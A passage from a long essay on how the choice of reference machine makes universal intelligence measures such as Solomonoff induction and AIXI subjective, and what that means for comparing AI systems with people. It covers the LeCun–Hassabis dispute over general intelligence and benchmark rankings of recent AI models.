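Swapping U and V in the same argument gives a bound in the other direction, with its own constant. Neither constant depends on x. Changing the machine therefore lowers each predictor's weight by at most a fixed factor and raises the mixture's total loss by at most a fixed number of bits. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

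The constant can still be as large as anyone wants. For any string x of a million irregular bits, we can build a machine that prints x if its program starts with 0 and, if the program starts with 1, runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. This machine is universal and adds at most one bit to the complexity of any other string, but the complexity of x falls from about a million bits to one. The invariance theorem still holds, because an interpreter for the new machine has to contain x. Sterkenburg stresses this point in *Solomonoff induction*. For two fixed machines, the complexities per bit of a lengthening sequence converge to each other, but on a given finite sequence the complexities for two machines can differ by any amount. All real data sets are finite, so the theorem can't by itself justify any particular ranking of predictors on them.

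Sterkenburg also argues that simplicity plays no role in Solomonoff's theory. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights in the mixture, and the same set of mixtures results if one generates the programs with a biased coin, which can make a long program more probable than a short one. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program of twenty 1s has a probability of about 12%, while a program of two 0s has a probability of 1%. The inequality in step 1 of the proof guarantees good prediction in the long run, and it holds for any positive weights, so Occam's razor seems to add nothing to the guarantee.

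Sterkenburg also objects that nobody could use the method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can do well on all computable sequences. For any such predictor, a program can run it to get its next prediction and then output whichever bit it rated less likely. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, although a copy of the program would predict every bit perfectly. Solomonoff's mixture avoids this problem because it isn't computable. People can approximate its predictions with more and more computing time, but they can never tell how close they are. Sterkenburg concludes that a universal prediction method in the full sense is impossible.

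### Why the machine matters more to an agent that acts

Leike and Hutter proved that no invariance theorem can exist for AIXI. Their main result concerns a *policy*, which is a rule that chooses an action given everything that has happened so far. A *universal mixture* is a mixture that gives positive weight to every environment in the sum, and each reference machine yields one.

Let π be any computable policy, ξ any universal mixture and ε any positive number. Then there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that, after any history in which the agent has followed π and the expected future reward of π under ξ is greater than ε, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one under ξ′.

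The proof constructs an environment in which disobedience leads to permanent low reward:

1. Define an environment T, the trap. As long as the agent follows π, the trap behaves exactly like ξ. After the first departure from π, it pays a reward of 0 forever.
2. Let ξ′ = ½T + (ε/2)ξ. This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps some weight.
3. While the agent follows π, T and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens. No observation can therefore favour one over the other. Their probabilities stay at 1/(1 + ε) for the trap and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.
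4. Following π is worth more than ε. Departing from it is worth 0 if the trap is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

For example, suppose that an agent pulls one of two levers in each round. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.02, the right lever would always give 1, and π is the policy of always pulling the left one. If ε is 0.01, the agent assigns the trap a probability of about 99%. Pulling the right lever then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so as long as the agent expects the left lever to keep giving 0.02, it never tries the right one and never learns that there is no trap. It collects a fiftieth of the available reward.

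In Leike and Hutter's prediction example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If it is dogmatic about a policy that gets a third of the bits right, it does worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because it has nothing to lose by departing from the policy whenever the policy's next prediction is almost sure to fail.

The interpreter that lets the dogmatic machine simulate the ordinary one takes at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is seven bits for ε = 0.01. A predictor that used the wrong machine would lose at most about seven bits over its whole life, but the agent with the levers loses 98% of the reward. One reason is that a seven-bit difference can change the weight of an environment by a factor of 128. In a predictor's loss, that factor becomes seven added bits, which hardly matter over a long sequence. In Υ,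 it multiplies a score between 0 and 1, so it is enough to move an agent from near the top to near the bottom. The other reason is that a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, which corrects bad weights over time, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it avoids.

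Three results about the measure of intelligence follow. Each holds for every positive ε:

- For any universal mixture ξ, there is another, ξ′, such that the AIXI built on ξ′ scores within ε of the lowest possible intelligence as measured with ξ.
- For the AIXI built on any ξ, there is a ξ′ under which that agent scores at most ε, although the ceiling is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a ξ′ under which it scores within ε of the ceiling. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

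The construction for the second result uses a new mixture that puts a weight of 1 − ε on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If that weight is 0.999, every agent scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001, depending only on its first action.

Leike and Hutter therefore call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". Their results support the relativist more strongly than the repeat-or-flip worlds did, because every machine they cover gives some weight to every computable environment. Changing the machine can change the order of the agents, their headroom, and which agent is best.

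Dropping the weights and relying on dominance doesn't help. An agent is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other agent dominates it there. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to count in its favour. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that contains all computable environments. If some agent B dominated an agent A, the two would act differently after some history. A program can then define an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that takes A's next action and 0 forever to any other. A does better than B in that environment, so B doesn't dominate A. Unlike the earlier argument against dominance, this proof doesn't use an average.

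These theorems are about the worst choice of machine, and Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural. Nobody has found a definition of "natural" that excludes them. One proposal is to require that the machine and some reference computer can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine can meet this requirement when π is a simple policy like doing nothing, because one interpreter is seven bits long and the length of the other depends mainly on the length of π's description. The requirement also means choosing a reference computer first. Markus Müller tried to avoid that by weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stable distribution he sought doesn't exist.

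The damage also depends on the environment, and the choice of machine matters most when some actions can't be undone. In a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, a mixture-based agent's reward approaches the best possible under any machine, provided the agent looks further and further ahead. Deliberate exploration helps in other environments too. One agent that explores this way, BayesExp, approaches the optimal value on average over time, whatever the machine. However, it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, because once inside it does as well as any agent could there.

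### Measuring program length from the observer's position

Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the problem of the reference machine by measuring program length relative to what they call the observer's *information vantage point*. This consists of a universal computer U and a string q that the computer can consult, which holds all the information available to the observer.

Their example is the text of *Hamlet*. Someone with no other resources needs the whole text to specify it. Someone with decompression software needs only a compressed file, someone with an Internet connection needs a one-line command, and someone who knows the play needs only its title. Simplicity in this sense means being easy to specify with the resources one already has.

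Let M_q be the Solomonoff mixture of all programs that can consult q. Take a rival predictor with code p, which may be of any length, and any data x. The theorem is

loss of M_q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I_q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on U. The quantity I_q(p : x) is the information that the rival's code holds about the data beyond what is in q. Its definition is log₂(M_{p,q}(x) / M_q(x)), the number of bits that the observer would save on x by being able to consult p as well. The proof extends the mixture bound:

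1. A mixture that can consult p includes the rival among its programs, so M_p(x) is at least the rival's probability for x, up to a constant factor.
2. A mixture that can consult both p and q can ignore q, so M_{p,q}(x) is at least M_p(x), again up to a constant factor.
3. The rival's advantage over M_q is log₂ of its probability for x divided by M_q(x). By steps 1 and 2, this is at most log₂(M_{p,q}(x) / M_q(x)) + c, which is I_q(p : x) + c.

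Suppose the data are the results of next year's thousand football matches, coded as 1 for a home win and 0 for anything else. A rival whose code contains the results has about a thousand bits of information about the data, and it can beat M_q by up to about a thousand bits. Suppose another rival's code instead contains a billion random digits unrelated to football. The ordinary mixture bound depends on the length of the code, so it allows this rival an advantage of billions of bits, while the new bound allows almost none.

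A further theorem shows that such information is very unlikely to arise by chance. If a process writes code p using q, coin tosses and a 10-bit program, the probability that p holds 30 or more bits of new information about the data is at most about 2^(−20), or one in a million, ignoring the constant. An engineer who has only the observer's information is therefore extremely unlikely to beat M_q by a wide margin.

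The theorem that past problems are no evidence about the next one still holds. Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic rival will do substantially better than M_q, not that M_q will predict accurately. Their claim resembles Schurz's defence of meta-induction.

### Whether the relativity has gone

The vantage point removes most of the arbitrariness in choosing a machine. If the observer has access to a better-suited computer, then q contains an interpreter for it, and using that computer lengthens a program by only the few bits that point to the interpreter. An AI system doesn't choose its vantage point either, because its engineers fixed it when they built the system. For an observer who wants to know how well anyone in the same position could predict, the weights then depend on facts about that position rather than on the observer's preferences.

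But different observers have different vantage points. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a computer with access to a finite store of information is equivalent to another universal computer with that information built in. Their version, oracle Solomonoff induction, is thus ordinary Solomonoff induction on that second machine. The reverse also holds, up to a constant, since any universal machine could be the one to which some observer's q points. The dependence on a machine has become a dependence on the observer's information, so comparing a person with an AI system still requires choosing whose information to use, and the two choices can give different ceilings.

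Even for one observer, some freedom remains in choosing the reference machine, because how easily the observer can reach a piece of information depends on how it is stored. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a Library of Babel that contains every possible 410-page book. Access to it would be useless, because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book. If someone displayed *Hamlet* on an altar there, the play would be easy to reach even though the library's contents were the same.

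An observer can also use its past in two ways. It can treat a long run of 0s as the beginning of the sequence to predict, and the mixture then becomes almost certain that the next bit is 0. Or it can put the run into q as background and start afresh, and the mixture then keeps a substantial probability for 1 however long the run is. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend treating the past as part of the sequence if the aim is to minimise total loss over a lifetime. Restarting gives a separate guarantee for each new episode but a weaker one for the total. The choice depends on the goal, as Majumdar said of scoring in general.

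Sterkenburg's objection to Solomonoff's original theory applies here too. Ebtekar and colleagues favour accessible predictors, but no program can compute M_q, so it isn't accessible. They present it as an ideal for unlimited computing power. A direct approximation runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program prefix a 2^(−n) share of the time. To compete with a fast rival whose code is 100 bits long, it may therefore need about 2¹⁰⁰ times as much computing as the rival.

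M_q is more useful as a ceiling. Up to the constant, and barring lucky guesses, it limits how well anyone can predict from a given vantage point. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using it to diagnose errors. For example, some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If M_q would make the same mistake with the same data, no better algorithm could fix the problem, and the classifier needs more information.

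People can estimate this ceiling from one side only, as with Kolmogorov complexity. Running more programs for longer can reveal that M_q does better than anyone thought, but it can't rule out that M_q does better still. Failing to find a better predictor therefore doesn't prove that existing ones have reached the ceiling.

### From prediction back to action

The vantage-point theorem applies to a predictor that states probabilities. Ebtekar and colleagues show that it fails for one that must guess 0 or 1 and is penalized for each mistake. An adversary can make every bit the opposite of the one to which M_q gives the higher probability, so every guess is wrong. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would have been right at least half the time. After 1,000 bits, the regret is therefore at least 500 mistakes, although the code for these rivals contains almost no information about the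 data. The adversary's sequence isn't computable, so it may never arise in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues also speculate that a modified bound could cover other kinds of loss.

Acting raises a harder problem, because the theorem compares two predictors on the same data, while an agent's actions help determine its data. The agent that keeps pulling the left lever predicts its payment of 0.02 perfectly well and has no regret as a predictor, but it misses the extra reward it would have received from the other lever. Ebtekar and colleagues expect models like AIXI, built on M_q, to help people anticipate how advanced AI systems will behave, but they prove no bound on how much reward such an agent could miss.

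An accurate account of the observer's information doesn't exclude the trap either. Leike and Hutter describe π as a "dogmatic ideology", and an observer's library may well contain one, with a full description of what happens to people who disobey it. The trap then has a short program relative to the library, so an agent that uses M_q would give it more weight than an agent without the library would. Whether this is a defect depends on the environment. For example, suppose every book an agent has read calls a certain mushroom deadly. An agent that never tries it avoids a permanent loss if the books are right and misses some good meals if they are wrong, but its own experience is the same in both cases.

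## What relativity implies for intelligence above the human level

Someone free to choose the reference machine can make almost any agent rank highest. Arguments about whether AI could surpass people usually concern a much smaller class of environments, but the choice of environments matters there too. That choice was central to a public argument in December 2025 between Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

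### The dispute of December 2025

LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence is "complete BS" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because people can't explore enough positions or hold enough of them in memory.

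Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the practical lesson of the no free lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the distribution it is learning. But he said that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. Given enough time, memory and data, such a system could in theory learn anything computable. In response to the chess example, he pointed out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, along with science and the 747.

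Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote "Demis is right". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun then called the disagreement largely semantic. LeCun conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, but said it is very inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

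Hassabis described what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory, while LeCun described what it does with the time and memory it has. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications. A person doing one per second without sleep would finish in eleven and a half days, and a laptop would finish in a fraction of a second. The person and the laptop are equal in Hassabis's sense, because both can compute the answer, but very unequal in LeCun's.

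Hassabis's sense is too weak to rank agents, since a cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine. It also doesn't distinguish running any program from learning any computable pattern. Putnam's argument shows that, for any computable predictor, some computable sequence defeats it at every step. A person given the program for that sequence can follow it, but no amount of data guarantees that a computable learner will find every such program by itself.

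LeCun's fraction has the opposite weakness, because it is tiny for every physical system. An agent with M bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴹ different states, so it can represent at most 2ᴹ functions. A hundred yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ functions that assign a yes or no to each combination. A machine with a trillion trillion bits of memory could still represent only a vanishing share of them. This count shows that humans are not universal, but the same is true of any possible AI, so the count doesn't measure the distance between them.

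### The fuller case for specialisation

LeCun and three co-authors set out his position at greater length in February 2026, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues). They argue that calling humans general is circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it.

Goldfeder and colleagues consider two defences of human generality. The first is that an ordinary educated person can do many different things, such as planning, walking and recognising objects. They answer that evolution tuned people for the skills that survival required, and that nobody would call the same person general after watching them try to play chess like a grandmaster. The second defence is that people can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. They answer with the example of Magnus Carlsen,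 widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who represents the limit of human adaptation to chess. It isn't hard to write a program that plays far better, so they conclude that he "is not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards.

They reply to Hassabis that they have not confused the two kinds of intelligence, because humans have neither. Humans can't act well in all computable environments, which is what Legg and Hutter meant by universal intelligence, and they can't adapt to every computable task within real limits on memory, time and attention. They also reply that even the claim that brains are approximately Turing complete is far from obvious.

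They then test well-known definitions of AGI against three requirements: the goal must be achievable, the definition must be consistent with the word "general", and progress towards the goal must be measurable. They argue that Legg and Hutter's definition fails because no finite system could perform well in every computable environment. Definitions based on human abilities fail, they say, because those abilities aren't general. They also reject OpenAI's definition, which concerns most economically valuable work, because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks.

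The second objection is to the word "general". Replacing it with "as versatile as a person" would avoid the objection without changing the system being described. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal, which is a fair point about research strategy but not about what is possible.

### Finite energy and unlimited tasks

The objection to universal definitions rests on the no free lunch theorem, restated in terms of energy. An agent with finite energy that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many. As the number of tasks grows, the energy available for each approaches zero.

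The energy argument is a claim about limited capacity, and it is logically independent of Wolpert's theorem. In the theorem, agents tie even with unlimited energy, because no amount of thinking reveals the label of an unseen case when all labellings count equally. The energy argument could hold even in a world where learning is easy, as long as each task needs its own share of effort.

The energy argument also depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose x units of effort on a skill give a score of x/(x + 1), and an agent has ten units of effort and faces a thousand tasks. A specialist cares about only one task, and a generalist cares about all of them equally. In the middle row of the table, half of the score on each task comes from a skill that all the tasks share, and half comes from a skill that only that task needs.

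| What the tasks share | Specialist on its own task | Specialist on each other task | Generalist on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.91 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Everything | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Goldfeder and colleagues describe the top row. In the middle row, the generalist puts all ten units into the shared skill, so it scores 0.45 whether there are a thousand tasks or a million. With a thousand, the specialist does better on its own task but worse on the other 999. Arithmetic is close to the bottom row. There are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers to add, and a child learns one procedure that works for all of them, though longer sums take longer.

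Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks at once can improve performance when the tasks share structure. When tasks compete for a network's capacity or push its parameters in conflicting directions, training on them together can make performance worse, which researchers call negative transfer. So how far a generalist falls behind a specialist depends on the tasks and has to be measured. Lin and colleagues' account of physics gives some reason to expect tasks to share structure.

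The argument also assumes that all tasks count equally, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero, so the weights have to shrink. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the ten heaviest tasks hold 99.9% of the total, and an agent that spreads its energy over those ten loses almost nothing by ignoring the rest. Legg and Hutter's weights shrink in a similar way as program length increases, so an agent can score high on their measure while failing in nearly all environments.

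Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument for limits, based on the difficulty of planning. Even simple formal versions of planning, in which an agent has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, quickly become intractable in the worst case. An agent that handles only some environments can exploit their structure and avoid those cases, so a broad agent with limited computation will fail at some problems that a narrow one could solve. This is a reason to expect the ceiling to be below a perfect score, but the worst cases are just as hard for people.

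### What "humans are specialised" implies

If human abilities fit a narrow range of tasks, there should be many tasks, such as chess and long multiplication, on which something else could do much better. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals use but people can't do well. They also cite research on biases in human judgement, and suggest building AI systems for problems where those biases matter, such as statistical inference with many variables.

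Each of these is evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level, because learning that people are far from the best at some task raises the estimated gap between people and the ceiling under any distribution of tasks that gives that task weight. The premise that humans are specialised therefore can't show that the limit is at the human level. It also doesn't settle how large the gap is on the tasks people are best at, where evolution may have left less room for improvement.

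Goldfeder and colleagues draw roughly the same conclusion. They see no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point for progress, or to expect the most capable AI systems to be good at the same things as people. They propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do useful things that humans can't. In a 2017 essay, Chollet used the same premise to argue against the prospect of AI far surpassing people. Since both sides use the premise, their disagreement must depend on other assumptions, such as how quickly better systems could design still better ones.

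Their proposal still depends on a choice of weights. It covers only "important" tasks, and they say they have not defined importance precisely, though they mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. They also want to measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, but a system can learn languages quickly and board games slowly, so combining these into a single speed requires deciding how much each counts. They consider the exact definition largely irrelevant to their argument, but it matters a good deal for judging whether a particular system has reached the goal.

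### When the weights make no difference

Some comparisons come out the same under all weights. Take two agents, A and H, and a class of environments. The difference between their generality scores under a distribution μ is

G(A; μ, B) − G(H; μ, B) = Σ_E μ(E) × (A's score in E − H's score in E).

Every distribution over the class ranks A at least as high as H exactly when A scores at least as high as H in every environment in the class. If A never scores lower, its average is at least as high whatever the weights. If A scores lower in even one environment, a distribution that puts all its weight there ranks H higher. The choice of weights can therefore reverse a ranking only when each agent scores higher than the other in some environment.

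Suppose there are two tasks, chess and translation. Novice and Generalist can do both to some degree, while Engine can only play chess. Team is Generalist with access to Engine, which it uses for chess.

| Agent | Chess | Translation | Average, 10% chess | Average, 50% chess | Average, 90% chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Generalist | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
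| Engine | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Team | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Generalist is ahead of Novice however much weight chess gets. Its lead varies from 0.1 to 0.3 as the weight on chess goes from 0 to 1, so people who weight chess differently would disagree only about the size of the lead. Engine is ahead of Generalist when chess has more than two thirds of the weight and behind when it has less, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two is more intelligent overall without specifying how much chess counts.

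Even if people beat an AI system on some task, that may matter very little. A system that leads people by 0.3 on every task but one, and trails by 0.1 on that one, has the higher average unless that task gets at least three quarters of the weight. Denying that such a system is ahead therefore requires defending a very lopsided set of weights.

Combining a specialist with a generalist can provide evidence about the ceiling. Team does everything Generalist does and plays chess as well as Engine, so it dominates both. Generalist's headroom is therefore at least 0.4 times the weight on chess, under any weights. The same reasoning applies to a person with a chess program. Every task at which some machine beats people adds to the headroom above an unaided person, provided the combined agent can tell which task it faces and the budget covers the machine. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly recommend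 building strong specialists for medicine and science and combining them.

Comparing agents by dominance has another advantage over comparing them by average. Dominance depends only on the order of the agents on each task, so it is unaffected by any change to the scoring that keeps that order. The same change can alter a ranking by average. If chess scores ran from 0 to 100 and translation scores from 0 to 1, chess would determine almost every ranking by average, even though no one had decided that it was important.

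Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to a dominance condition. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that he defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Such a system would match people on every cognitive task, so nobody would need to weight the tasks to compare the two. The definition is also demanding, since a system missing even one capability would fail it. Hassabis said current systems were "nowhere near" it.

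Comparing agents by dominance works only within a limited class of environments, since Leike and Hutter proved that no policy dominates another over all computable environments. Anyone who compares human and artificial agents this way must therefore exclude some environments. But excluding environments is a smaller commitment than choosing exact weights for them, and two people who disagree about the weights can still agree on what to exclude.

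### How often the profiles of AI models cross

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. It measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

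These numbers imply a strong common ranking with many exceptions. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two randomly chosen models swap places between two benchmarks about 23% of the time, or about 20% within a category and 25% across categories. Some of those swaps happen by luck between models with nearly equal abilities.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The newer model usually does better on nearly all of them. Among models released at about the same time, pairs in which each model beats the other on some tasks should be more common than we would expect from the median correlation.

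Another Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, uses principal component analysis, which finds a few dimensions that explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. It found one large dimension, which reflects strong models doing well across benchmarks, and a smaller one that was borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the smaller dimension tend to be good at tasks that require them to take a series of actions on their own, but worse at vision and mathematics.

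According to *ADELE technical blog*, one study found three underlying abilities in language models and another found only one, mainly because they tested different models and their benchmarks covered too little of the range of cognitive tasks. So even the number of abilities a study finds depends partly on the models and tasks it samples. A forum post, *General capability*, adds that people design benchmarks partly in response to the models they have. If people choose tests on which new models improve, the results will tend to agree more than results from a random selection of tasks would.

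Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into a single index. Its scale is arbitrary, with one older model fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says the index has no maximum, so it can't measure distance from a ceiling. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, as Engine would.

The newest models show both kinds of pair. Arena is a website where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one, and it turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives its ratings for the last week of November 2026:

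| Model | Overall rating | Front-end coding rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 1769 ± 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 1820 ± 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 ± 4 | 1658 ± 6 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of Kimi K3 on both the overall and front-end coding lists, so no weighting of the lists can reverse the models' order. Gemini leads Claude Opus 5.5 overall but trails it on front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), and both gaps are larger than the margins of error. By the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer Gemini's answer about 53% of the time overall and Claude's about 57% of the time for front-end coding. If the lists were separate tasks scored by win rate, Gemini would be ahead of Claude as long as coding had less than about 28% of the weight. The comparison isn't exact, because Claude ran at a higher effort setting on the coding list and the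 votes record users' preferences rather than correctness.

Two broad rankings can also disagree. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Arena's overall list puts Gemini ahead, 1527 to 1502. Each list averages over a wide range of problems, but their creators chose different problems and scoring methods.

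### Generalists against specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry will not fold proteins as well as one built only for proteins. They cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved protein structure prediction because its designers chose its architecture and training for that one problem. But they add that a broad system could match the specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each problem to the right one, as some current networks do with subsets of their parameters.

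With that exception, the prediction concerns how engineers should build a system rather than what a system can achieve. A collection of specialists with a good router counts as one agent, like Team. In a real example, Goldblum and colleagues combined two image classifiers, each far ahead of the other on one collection of photographs. The combination matched the better classifier on both collections but fell short of one of them on a third, so a combination doesn't always match its best specialist.

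Chess shows the clearest gap between a specialist and a generalist when the generalist is a person. It also shows that a general method can produce specialists. DeepMind's program AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, and trained a separate network for each game. Goldfeder and colleagues correctly say that such methods still succeed by exploiting strong structure that the games share. The scope of the learning method was therefore three games, while each trained network played only one. Whether AlphaZero is a generalist depends on whether we are judging the method or a trained network.

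Goldblum and colleagues' success in applying an image network to tables of data shows that a poorly matched learner can still do well. But a crossing depends on whether a method designed for tables, such as a collection of decision trees, does even better, and a bound on the network's error doesn't show which does better.

General-purpose models lead in coding. The top models on Arena's front-end list, such as Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, also rank near the top overall. This is evidence against the idea that a broad model must perform much worse on particular tasks, though companies chose which models to submit, so the list isn't a controlled comparison. Computer security may be moving toward specialised models. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing.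 Without the same test on OpenAI's general model, it's unclear how much the specialisation helped.

Cost can also change which system ranks higher. Meta released Muse Ember to do repetitive work while a larger model does the planning. Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8. A user with a fixed budget can therefore give Ember 80 times as much text, which may be worth more than better answers if the task is to sort a million simple records. The two could swap places on the same task if the budget changes.

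### One model, two scores

The software around a model can change its score as much as switching to a different model would. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from ARC Prize in which a system has to work out the rules by playing. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, at a cost of $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that relies on OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting both scores at the end of October.

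OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once researchers let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, while Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

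Astra's scores in the two setups differed by 37 points, although the puzzles and the model's parameters were the same. Neither the environments nor the weights assigned to them can explain that difference. Astra with better memory management is either a different agent or the same agent with a larger budget. A rival that scored 80% in both setups would beat Astra in one and lose to it in the other. These results support LeCun's insistence on real constraints, but they also show that engineers can loosen some of those constraints within weeks, without training a new model.

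Astra's score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room for improvement on this test. This limit comes from the test's maximum score of 100%, so an agent that does better than Astra on harder puzzles of the same kind would score nearly the same here. The test also falls far short of covering everything people mean by AGI. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of such work.

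### Where people are still ahead

The largest reversals in ranking from one task to another are probably between AI systems and people. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tried to place human performance on Epoch AI's scale, but some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. A single scale of difficulty can't describe both groups, so the post rates each model on four separate skills instead.

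LeCun relies on crossings of this kind to argue against claims that superintelligence has arrived. Kahn reports that at Davos in January 2026, LeCun said AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are no household robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. In November 2026, when Musk said superintelligence had arrived, LeCun mocked him by pointing out that fully self-driving cars still didn't exist, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

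If LeCun is right about driving, no AI system dominates people over a class of tasks that includes it. He hasn't shown that people have the higher average, which depends on how heavily driving and housework are weighted relative to mathematics and programming. He attributes the gap to current methods, not to a permanent limit, saying that language is easy and that AI systems need models of the physical world. His new company is trying to build such models from video. If it succeeds, there will be fewer cases in which people do better at some tasks and machines at others, and fewer rankings of the two will depend on how tasks are weighted.
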